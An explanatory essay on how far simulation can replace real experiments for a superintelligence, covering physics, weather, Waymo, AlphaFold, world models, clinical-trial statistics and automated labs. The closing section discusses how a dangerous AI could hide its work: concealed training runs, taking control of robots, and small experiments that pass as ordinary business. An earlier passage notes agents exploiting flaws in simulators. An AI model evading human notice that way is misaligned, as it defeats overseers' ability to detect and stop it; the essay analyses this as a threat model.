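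Since 1926, physicists have had the equation that governs nearly all of chemistry, but they can rarely solve it exactly. An electron's spin has two basic states, up and down, and a full description of *n* interacting spins needs a number for every combination, or 2ⁿ numbers. That is about 10¹⁵ numbers for 50 spins and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

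Chemists therefore approximate. The computation needed for one of their most trusted methods grows with the seventh power of a molecule's size, so doubling the size takes 128 times as much. Less demanding methods work well for many ordinary materials but become unreliable when electrons strongly influence one another. Experimenters discovered high-temperature superconductors in 1986, sixty years after the equation, and physicists still disagree about how they work.

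This is the least troubling of the four kinds of error for a closed loop. The equation determines the answer, much as the rules of chess determine the best move, so a better algorithm could reveal new facts about real materials without new measurements. A system far better than people at mathematics would probably find such algorithms. It couldn't expect to solve every case, because computer scientists have proved the general problem hard enough that they expect even quantum computers to fail on the worst examples, though real materials may be easier.

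### Small errors that grow

Weather forecasters can solve their equations well enough to make useful forecasts, but better measurements extend those forecasts only slowly, because the remaining errors keep doubling. If errors double every two days, measurements ten times more accurate extend a forecast by 6.6 days, and extending it by a month would require measurements about 33,000 times more accurate.

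Even this is optimistic, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. A mistake about a thunderstorm can double within hours. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that measuring finer and finer detail would therefore add less and less. In a standard model of turbulence, each halving of the smallest feature that forecasters can measure adds about 0.63 times as much forecast time as the halving before. If the first adds a day, unlimited halvings add

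1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … ≈ 2.7 days.

Weather forecasters deal with chaos by running the same simulation about 50 times from slightly different starting points. If nearly every run brings a storm ashore in the same place, they can be fairly confident it will land there. Chaos also matters less for averages. A simulator can estimate how much rain a region gets in a typical decade without predicting whether it will rain on a particular Tuesday. Many engineering questions are also about averages, such as how much lift a wing produces in turbulent air.

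### Starting facts that nobody has measured

A rival's intentions are harder to deal with, because there may be no measurement to improve. In Lee's example of an invasion of Taiwan, one of the unknowns on Understanding AI's list is whether American public opinion would favour intervening. Suppose a plan succeeds in 90% of simulated wars when the United States stays out and in 10% when it joins. If the probability that it joins is *q*, the plan's chance of success is

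0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q* = 0.9 − 0.8*q*.

If the simulator is otherwise accurate, another million simulated wars would make the 90% and 10% figures more precise, but they wouldn't change anyone's estimate of *q*.

Simulated practice can work even when some facts are hidden. Libratus, a poker program that learned largely by playing against itself, beat four leading professionals in 2017 without seeing their cards. In two-player poker, a player who has seen only her own two cards knows that her opponent holds one of 1,225 possible pairs, all equally likely before the betting starts. A program can therefore work out a strategy that does well on average against all of them. No one can list a government's possible plans this way, and its leaders may not have decided yet. Planners can still vary each unknown in a simulation to learn which ones change the result, so that they know what to find out.

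### Failures that nobody has thought of

SpaceX lost its third Falcon 1 rocket in August 2008 because a new engine kept producing a little thrust after it shut down. The lower stage separated, then ran into the upper one. Engineers had fired the engine on the ground but noticed no leftover thrust, because the pressure left in the engine was lower than air pressure at sea level. In the near-vacuum at the edge of space, the leftover thrust was enough to cause a collision. SpaceX lengthened the pause between shutdown and separation, and its next rocket reached orbit less than two months later.

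The physics was simple, and a simulator that included the leftover thrust would have predicted the crash. A simulator that omitted it would have shown a successful separation every time, even over a million runs. A superintelligence might well have thought to include it, since it could check far more possible interactions than a team of engineers can. But it couldn't use the simulator to find out whether it had missed any other interactions.

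### The robot hand

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI tried to overcome several of these errors at once in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). They trained the program that controls a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation, then tested it on a real hand and cube. Ordinary software calculated which faces to turn, so the program had to learn only how to turn them without dropping the cube. This took about 13,000 years of simulated practice, which 920 computers and 64 AI chips produced over several months.

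The researchers narrowed the gap between simulation and reality partly by correcting the simulator with measurements from the real hand. They sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands and compared how the joints moved. In the original simulation, the two outer joints of each finger bent by about the same amount, but in the real hand the joint nearer the palm bent first. The researchers added simulated tendons and pulleys, then adjusted the settings to make the movements match as closely as possible.

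OpenAI couldn't model a Rubik's cube accurately enough to train its robot hand in a single simulated world, so it used domain randomisation, which means training in many slightly different ones. Friction, the cube's size, the delay before a motor responds and gravity varied from one world to the next. A program that can handle all of these worlds may be able to handle the real one as another variation.

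Choosing how much to vary each property used to take months of manual adjustment, so the researchers automated it. Training began in a single simulated world that matched measurements of the real hand. The system then repeatedly set one property to the edge of its current range and tested the control program there. The range widened if the program did well and narrowed if it did badly. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with a true value of 9.8.

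| Test | In simulation | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Error in judging the cube's orientation, no randomisation | 4.0° | 128.8° |
| The same, with randomisation | 6.5° | 7.8° |
| Block turns in a row (maximum 50), ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| The same, automatic ranges, equal training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| The same, automatic ranges, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two rows are for the camera system that tracked the cube, and the others are for a simpler task with a solid block. Scores in simulation were a poor guide to performance on the robot. Without randomisation, the camera system was more accurate in simulation but useless outside it. In the block task, the two programs with equal training scored similarly in simulation, but one did about five times as well as the other in reality.

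The cube itself was much harder. Solving it from the test position took 43 successful moves in a row. The best program managed this in two of ten attempts when sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces, and never with cameras alone. A 20% success rate over 43 moves corresponds to about 96% reliability per move, and succeeding nine times in ten would have required about 99.8%. Small remaining errors in a simulation can therefore make a long task fail.

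The hand also adapted as it worked. In simulated tests, its first turn of the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, and after the researchers disabled a joint, the hand gradually learned to work without it. This gives some support to the idea that varied simulations can teach a system how to learn, although most of what this program learned to estimate, such as the cube's size, was something the researchers had deliberately varied in the simulator.

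Randomisation helps when a property's value is uncertain, but it helps less when the simulator leaves the property out. Akkaya and colleagues therefore added random disturbances to stand in for effects they hadn't modelled, and their robot hand could still make several moves while wearing a rubber glove or with some fingers tied together. However, when they reran a control program from their earlier project on the hand, its average fell from 18.8 block turns to 4.0, presumably because the hardware had changed. Even an accurate simulator may therefore need new measurements after the machine is repaired.

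### Driving among people

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provides a much bigger test. In August 2021, Waymo (2021) reported more than 20 million miles on public roads and over 20 billion in simulation, or about a thousand simulated miles for each real one. The real miles were important to the simulation. Waymo (2021) had explained in July that its simulator drew on all 20 million of them, along with government crash records and studies of how ordinary people drive.

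Waymo's newest simulator, the Waymo World Model, can generate scenes that its cars have never recorded. When Waymo (2026) introduced it in February, the fleet had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. The simulator is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that learned from a huge variety of videos to generate scenes that a user can move around in. Waymo trained it further to produce the readings of a car's laser distance sensors as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather with a typed request, replay a real drive with a different decision, or place an elephant in the road. They can also turn a dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

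One of the scenes Waymo showed was a flooded suburban street. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water on a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and restricted where they could drive when flooding was likely, according to a filing with the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). What the cars had practised isn't public. But the incident shows that even with a simulator that can generate floods, someone has to notice that the car responds badly to one on a faster road.

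Construction zones caused similar trouble. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that several cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps in April, and that seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. All the affected cars had corrected software by the end of June. Waymo had also recalled more than 3,000 vehicles the previous December because some had driven past stopped school buses, according to The Next Web (2026). Developers tend to discover such failures on the road, though with a large fleet they find them sooner, and one update then corrects every car.

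Waymo (2026) calculates that across 220 million driverless miles to March 2026, its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. It estimates that the cars avoided 47 such crashes, which implies that they had about three where people would have had 50. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a later company figure of 95% across 271 million miles.

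Independent evidence shows a smaller effect in the same direction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. Infobae cites critics who point out that the comparison includes people driving old cars or not paying attention, so part of the difference may come from good automatic braking.

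When Lee wrote his sceptical article, he thought billions of simulated miles hadn't made Waymo's software superhuman, and he noted that its driverless service didn't use freeways. The service now uses them, and its crash rates are lower than the average human driver's where it operates. His argument that a realistic simulator depends on real data has held up better. Waymo now drives over four million miles a week, so it collects as many real miles in five weeks as it had in total in 2021. Nobody outside the company can tell how safe the cars would be if Waymo had simulated as many miles but driven fewer real ones.

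### Proteins and weather

AlphaFold replaced many experiments on protein shapes without simulating the physics. A protein is a long chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape. An atom-by-atom simulation of folding covers about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds per step, so a protein that takes a millisecond to fold needs around 5 × 10¹¹ steps, and many proteins take longer.

DeepMind trained the 2020 version of AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein shapes from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that laboratories began filling in 1971. The program also compared each protein with related ones from other species. If two distant links in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch when the protein folds. Part of the training resembled a closed loop, because DeepMind used an earlier version to predict the shapes of about 350,000 more proteins and then trained on the predictions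 with the highest confidence scores.

Judges tested AlphaFold on proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published, and its typical error was about the width of an atom. DeepMind has since released predictions for over 200 million proteins, more than a thousand for every measured shape in the training data. This is probably the best example of a computer replacing laboratory work, though half a century of that work made it possible. AlphaFold is less reliable where its training data is less informative, for example on proteins that keep changing shape or on the effects of a mutation that changes a single amino acid.

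Learned weather models still depend on measurements of the real atmosphere. DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, trained on 39 years of global weather records. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one AI chip, while a conventional forecast can take hours on a supercomputer, and it was more accurate than the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures DeepMind tested. But its training records combined readings from satellites, balloons and weather stations with a physics simulator that filled the gaps. Every new forecast also has to start from current observations, and errors in those observations still grow as the forecast reaches further ahead.

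In 2025, Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all the strongest tropical cyclones, Categories 3 to 5, from the training data of another learned weather model. The model still forecast ordinary weather well but couldn't accurately forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model retained some skill there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms in other oceans. So a learned model can apply a pattern in a new place but may fail on an event more extreme than any in its training data. A simulator based on the equations of physics has an advantage here, because the equations also apply to storms that nobody has recorded.

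### Practising inside a learned world

A neural network can learn a world model from recordings, and an agent can then practise inside it without acting in the real environment. The model predicts the next image from the most recent images and an action, such as pressing a key or turning a wheel.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used this method to train an agent called Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft. They trained it in three stages.

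1. **Learn the world.** The researchers used 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, including every movement of the mouse and press of a key. They added noise to the images and trained a network to restore each one, given the earlier images and the player's actions.
2. **Imitate.** They trained the agent to copy what the players did and to predict when an action would complete a task and earn a reward.
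3. **Practise.** The agent then played inside the world model. Reinforcement learning made actions more likely when they turned out better than expected, while a penalty kept the agent from straying too far from how people play.

The agent then played 1,000 hour-long games of the real Minecraft. It found diamonds in 0.7% of them, which no agent had done before without practising in the game itself. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of games, compared with 11% for an agent that started from an existing vision and language model and only imitated the players. Experienced players find a diamond in about 20 minutes, so Dreamer 4 is far from superhuman, but practising in a learned world took it further than imitation.

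Dreamer 4 used more real experience than its predecessor. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the earlier system, which had no human recordings and found diamonds in Minecraft within 100 million steps of play, or about 58 days at normal speed. Dreamer 4's recordings add up to 106 days. Its advantage is that it learned from experience people already had, which matters a great deal for a robot that could break itself or hurt someone while it learns.

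Most of the recordings don't need to include the actions. When the researchers supplied actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model predicted their effects between 85% and 100% as well as when it had actions for every hour, depending on the measure. It could also predict the effects of actions in two other regions of the game where it had seen only video. This suggests that developers could train world models on the enormous amount of video online. But when the researchers left out the video of one of those regions, the model generated that region poorly, much as the weather model did poorly with storms missing from its records.

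World models also make mistakes that a conventional simulator wouldn't. Dreamer 4's world model keeps track of only the last 9.6 seconds, so things that have been out of view for longer may have changed when the player looks back. Objects the player is carrying sometimes turn into other objects. A person who tried 16 tasks inside the model completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. That earlier model tended to add large structures the player hadn't built.

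A world model can also be too optimistic. If it learns mainly from successful games, it will predict that risky plans usually succeed. Hafner and colleagues avoided this by training their model's predictions on a random selection of play. Even so, an agent that practises long enough inside a flawed model will tend to find and exploit the model's flaws, as happened when aircraft brakes were evolved in a simulator. This is one reason to keep the agent close to human behaviour, although this also limits how far it can go beyond what people do.

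Genie 3 can generate a much wider range of scenes than Dreamer 4's model, but Hafner and colleagues say models of its kind still have trouble simulating the precise physics of how objects interact. These models also often need many chips to run a single scene. Waymo notes that longer scenes are harder to keep stable, and has made a more efficient version of its model to help with this.

Sceptics argue, in Transformer's summary, that a model can't generate realistic data about messy situations until it understands them, and can't understand them without such data. Waymo's simulated elephant is a partial answer, because the model can combine what it learned about elephants from videos with what it learned about roads from driving. The result looks convincing, but someone would have to check it against real elephants to know whether they react to cars in the same way.

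### Where simulation settles the question

A simulation can settle a question when it contains everything that affects the answer, or when people have already measured enough similar cases. The United States, for example, hasn't run a nuclear explosive test since 1992. Its laboratories judge whether the existing weapons still work partly by simulation, which they can check against more than 1,000 earlier explosions and continuing smaller experiments. This works because the weapons have stayed close to the tested designs.

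A superintelligence could probably extend this range a long way. It could find better approximations for quantum physics, combine old measurements that nobody had thought to combine, and work through many more possible failures before building anything. It might answer questions that now take people years of experiments, especially in chemistry and materials science. It would still need new observations to learn a rival's plans or the current state of the atmosphere, and to find effects that its simulator leaves out.

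For those problems, simulation can narrow the candidates. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 candidate coatings would survive a year in seawater, and a simulator passes 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. It would pass nine good coatings and about 100 bad ones, leaving engineers about 109 to test instead of 10,000. They could test them all at once, but the test would still take a year. And if the simulator left out a species of bacteria that eats a chemical in every coating it passed, all of them might fail, and the engineers would find out only when they pulled the samples out of the water.

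## How fast real data can be collected

How fast a superintelligence could learn about the world depends on what makes each kind of measurement slow. Money can pay for more tests, but it can't shorten a test that requires leaving a coating in seawater for a year.

### What makes experiments slow

Some processes take time that neither money nor extra laboratories can shorten. Gut bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, human cells in a dish take about a day, and a laboratory mouse lives for two or three years. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work as a biologist, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that experiments on animals can take months, and experiments on people years or decades. An AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing, according to Transformer. Amodei adds that scientists could double the human lifespan within a decade and not yet know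 that they had. Intelligence can help only by finding something quicker to measure, such as a chemical in the blood that shows how fast someone is ageing.

A shortage of instruments is easier to fix. A company can buy a thousand microscopes within months, and an AI without robots can tell people what to do with them. Larger machines take longer, and the Large Hadron Collider took about ten years to build. Amodei says particle physicists still have many theories and too little data to choose between them. He doubts superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

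Money can also reduce noise by paying for more measurements, but averaging 100 of them makes the random error only ten times smaller. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that every measurement shares, such as one caused by a badly calibrated thermometer, and someone has to work out that the error exists.

Data on a rare event can be collected faster if the event can happen in many places at once. Physicists want to know whether protons ever decay, and experiments show that the average proton would take more than 10³⁴ years to do so by the route tested most closely. A Japanese detector can look for decays without waiting that long because it monitors 50,000 tonnes of water, which contains over 10³⁴ protons. It has not detected one yet. By contrast, people last saw a star explode in our own galaxy in 1604, and spending more money would not make the next explosion happen sooner.

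Many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. A researcher with enough money can sometimes avoid the wait by paying for every possible next step in advance. If each experiment has two possible results, she could do five rounds' work in the time of one by running 31 experiments at once and ignoring the 26 that turned out not to matter. Twenty rounds would take over a million experiments. This doesn't work if an experiment needs something the last one produced, such as a new generation of mice. A more intelligent researcher might predict some results well enough to skip those experiments, which is probably the main way intelligence saves time here.

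### Thirty thousand people for one answer

Suppose that 10% of patients with some illness recover within a year, and a new drug would raise this to 11%. Researchers give the drug to one group and a placebo to another. They want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, and accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of people they need in each group is about

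*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error rates the researchers chose, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the recovery rates. With rates of 0.10 and 0.11, *n* is about 14,700, so the whole trial needs nearly 30,000 people.

If 100 hospitals each enrol ten patients a week, recruiting about 30,000 patients takes 30 weeks, and the researchers then wait a year for the last patient's result. With 1,000 hospitals, recruitment takes three weeks, but the wait is still a year, so the trial shortens only from about 19 months to 13. A superintelligent statistician could need somewhat fewer patients by adjusting for age and health, but couldn't get a reliable answer from 500.

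A better drug would help far more, because the number of people needed falls with the square of the difference between the groups. A trial of a drug that raised recovery from 10% to 20% would need only about 200 people per group. Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and notes that regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months. Pfizer and BioNTech still enrolled about 44,000 people in their trial, partly to look for side effects and partly so that enough of them would catch the disease within a few months.

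The researchers could also measure something that responds sooner than recovery does. If the drug shifts a chemical in the blood by half its normal spread between patients, 63 people per group are enough, and the result might come within weeks. But the chemical has to be a reliable guide to recovery. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. A trial of about 1,500 patients then found 63 deaths among those taking either of two of these drugs and 26 among those taking a placebo. The drugs had suppressed the irregular heartbeats but also killed patients, which researchers learned only by running the slower trial.

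According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. He expects AI to replace some of the steps, for instance by predicting whether a drug is poisonous without tests on several animal species, or by using records of earlier patients in place of some of the placebo group. If records replaced the whole placebo group, researchers would need to recruit only half as many people. But the earlier patients may have been sicker or had worse care, and such differences could easily hide an improvement of one percentage point or make one appear where there was none.

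### Twenty questions

Choosing experiments well can save much more than this. Suppose there are a million possible explanations, one of them is right, and each experiment gives a reliable yes or no. Testing the explanations one at a time takes about half a million experiments on average. A researcher who can always find an experiment that rules out half of the remaining explanations needs only twenty, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

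The twenty experiments might even be able to run at the same time. If the researcher numbers the explanations in binary, she can use each experiment to find one digit of the correct explanation's number, and no experiment depends on another's result. But a real experiment can rarely rule out half the explanations at once. A biologist looking for the gene behind some trait, for example, can't switch off half a cell's genes to see whether the trait disappears, because the cell would die.

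Noise raises the number quickly. If each answer is wrong with probability *e*, it provides only

1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

bits of information, where a reliable answer provides one bit.

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Experiments needed, at best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 10% | 38 |
| 20% | 72 |
| 45% | about 2,800 |

Better instruments have the opposite effect. An experiment with 1,000 distinguishable results, instead of two, could pick out the right explanation in two steps.

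The drug trial used nearly 30,000 people to answer one yes-or-no question. Twenty such trials, each depending on the last, would take nearly 600,000 people and more than twenty years. A clever researcher can reduce half a million experiments to twenty, but can't get below twenty without a more informative kind of experiment, and can't make any of them quicker just by thinking. If the right explanation isn't among the million because nobody has thought of it, the twenty answers will point to a wrong one or to none.

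### "Marginal returns to intelligence"

Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to production when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei suggests asking the same question about intelligence, and calls the answer the "marginal returns to intelligence". He thinks five things limit these returns: the speed of the outside world, missing data, inherently unpredictable problems, constraints people impose, and the laws of physics.

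He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses they would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. His estimate falls between those of people who expect such an AI to transform the world within days and those who expect shortages of data and slow institutions to cancel most of its advantage.

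Amodei bases his tenfold figure on how biology has advanced so far. He thinks over half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, and many of the discoveries began as small projects, which suggests that skill matters more than expensive searching. Many also don't depend on one another, so the AIs could work on hundreds at once. Some seem to have come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

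The CRISPR example is less convincing than it looks. In 1987, nobody could have known what the odd repeated sequences in a bacterium's DNA were for. Researchers recognised fragments of viruses between the repeats only around 2005, when they had enough viral genomes to compare, and an experiment in 2007 confirmed that the fragments protect bacteria. A smarter biologist would also have needed that data, so a lack of imagination explains only part of the 25 years.

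Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat and improve them. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years than to 100 years in one. This makes sense if AIs can run any number of projects at once but can't speed up any of them. If a round of animal experiments takes six months, ten years allow 20 successive rounds and one year allows two.

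The economist Benjamin Jones has turned the idea into a model. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, assumes that slow tasks hold back fast ones, and bases the strength of this effect on estimates from hundreds of scientific fields. In a typical field, if AI became infinitely good at some tasks, and *f* is the share of the research budget that used to go to all the others, progress would speed up by at most

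1/*f*².

About a third of research spending goes on things other than people. If all of these became infinitely productive, *f* would be 2/3 and progress would speed up 2.25-fold. If only half of them did, because the rest were telescopes, buildings and chemicals, the speed-up would be only 1.44-fold. AI would have to take over human work to exceed 2.25-fold. If it also did a quarter of the researchers' tasks, the limit would be fourfold, and if it did nine-tenths, 225-fold. Amodei's tenfold speed-up would require slightly more than half. These last three results assume that all laboratory equipment becomes infinitely productive too, so they are too optimistic for fields that rely on experiments.

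The model also overestimates the speedup when extra money can't accelerate the remaining tasks, such as waiting for mice to grow old. One factor of 1/*f* comes from no longer waiting for the tasks that AI does, and the other comes from moving the saved money to the remaining tasks. If that money doesn't help, the limit is closer to 1/*f*. With half of the budget in such tasks, progress would double instead of quadrupling.

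Some critics find Amodei too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter sees no argument for why AI would remain only slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei had written in a footnote that AI would probably build better AI, but that other limits would soon matter more. This answers the objection well for experiments that take a fixed time, but less well for those a smarter system would find a way to avoid.

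Others doubt that more intelligence would help as much as he thinks. *Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work*, from the Brookings Institution, models an economy in which computing grows much faster than machinery and physical labour, and finds that the returns to intelligence level off. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, suspects that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which has a limit, rather than building a taller tower. A player of twenty questions who halves the possibilities every time has reached such a limit and can't get better. But scientists are seldom near it, so his comparison is a weak reason to expect little from smarter ones.

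Amodei has since put more emphasis on AI improving itself, and says in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI may be only one or two years from building its successor without human help. His company, Anthropic, still accepts in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the physical world would slow such a system down, since more intelligence can't, for example, reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

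### Laboratories that run themselves

Robots can run more experiments and work day and night. A-Lab, at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is the best-known early example. Its robots mix powders and heat them in furnaces, then use X-rays to identify what they have made. Software takes recipes from published research and changes them when they fail. A-Lab's developers reported in *Nature* in November 2023 that the lab had tried 355 recipes in 17 days and made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted.

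Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab hadn't made any new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds, in which certain atoms were mixed at random instead of arranged in the predicted pattern. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, defended it as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, but accepted that human experts could analyse the data better. The robots worked quickly enough, but the lab misidentified what they had made, and a system that learned from such results would have learned from errors.

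Ceder is now chief science officer of Radical AI, a New York company whose laboratory can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day, according to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). The company's software screens billions of possible compositions to choose which to make. At 25 a day, the laboratory would take about 110,000 years to test a billion alloys, and a thousand such laboratories would take 110. Nearly all the time saved therefore has to come from predicting which alloys aren't worth making. Some properties also take longer to measure. For example, engineers need to know how much an alloy stretches under load inside a hot engine, and those tests can last more than a year.

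Rock-Torcivia also repeats a claim that researchers who use AI discover 44% more materials. That number matches the main result of a 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student. MIT announced in 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data, so it is safer to ignore the claim.

AI can now suggest experiments much faster than robots can run them. The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that produced 1,933 hypotheses about yeast and 16 amino acids, but tested hypotheses about only five of the amino acids. One finding was that a related chemical, aminoadipate, partly protects yeast from formic acid. A language model designed the experiments and robots did most of the physical work. People did the rest and decided what the system could study.

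Preparing the robots also takes time. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, can run 5 to 10 times more experiments with a robot than by hand, but planning an experiment for it can take weeks, according to the laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments*. If a job takes ten weeks by hand, and a robot does it in one week after three weeks of planning, the whole job takes four weeks, which is 2.5 times faster rather than ten. The laboratory has therefore built an AI system that translates a scientist's request into instructions for the robot. Robots also break down, and graduate students sometimes have to fix them (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*).

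Investors expect much more than this. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, co-founded Periodic Labs in 2025 to have AI direct experiments in physics and chemistry, and the company started with $300 million. In October 2026, days after OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, the Chinese article *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (机器之心, 2026) reported his view that AI should move on from mathematics to the laboratory. Some of the manuscripts came with formal proofs that software could check immediately, but if an AI predicts a new superconductor, someone has to make it, cool it and measure its resistance.

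### Data that arrive at digital speed

Real data can also come from outside laboratories. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new website design raises the share of visitors who click a button from 10% to 11%. This is the same statistical problem as the drug trial, so it also needs 30,000 people. But a site with ten million visitors a day gets that many in about four minutes, and the company learns almost immediately whether each one clicked.

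Software provides data faster still, because the experiment is just running a program. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up some code that trains a small AI. The model changes the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, but the comparison between models is fair.

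AI can also discover facts about existing software at this speed. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important software within weeks. Few people, if any, had known about each flaw, and AI needed only computers to find them. People now struggle to repair the flaws as quickly as AI finds them.

Digital data are much less useful for studying slow effects. A company can learn in minutes which headline people click, but not whether reading its articles for ten years makes them better informed. Records of what people already do can also mislead. If people who take a certain vitamin live longer, the vitamin may help, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. Finding out which is true usually requires an experiment in which researchers choose who gets the vitamin. Online interaction is most useful for learning how people react to words and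 pictures, so a system could probably improve at persuasion, including fraud, much faster than at medicine.

### What people could see and refuse

A system that needs a trial of 30,000 patients also needs the cooperation of doctors, regulators and the patients, any of whom can refuse. If it needs robots, someone has to supply them. Companies can refuse to share data about their work, and Forethought notes that AI developers currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Even Davidson's plan to record people at work would need the agreement of thousands of employees and their employers.

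A system that can improve using only computers needs far less cooperation. Its electricity use might still reveal it, but Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. A data centre training a dangerous model could look the same from outside as one running a model that answers customers' questions.

The need for real data would give people some time to notice a dangerous system and stop it, because even a system that hid its work would have to wait for cells to grow. It is less certain that people would notice. Amodei points out that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met, and that an AI could take control of existing robots. A testing laboratory might see nothing unusual about an order from an AI.

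People might also knowingly help, because patients want new drugs and companies want to sell them. Automation also removes some of the people who could object. Amodei argues that trained soldiers are more likely than autonomous drones to refuse an illegal order, and the same argument applies to laboratory technicians. Some dangers don't require new experiments at all. A system that can already find thousands of security flaws could do serious harm without learning any biology.

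The protection would also weaken as the system became more intelligent, because a system that was better at choosing experiments could run smaller ones, which fewer people would see. Nobody could keep a trial of 30,000 people secret, but a study of 126 people, or twenty orders to a commercial laboratory, could pass for ordinary business.
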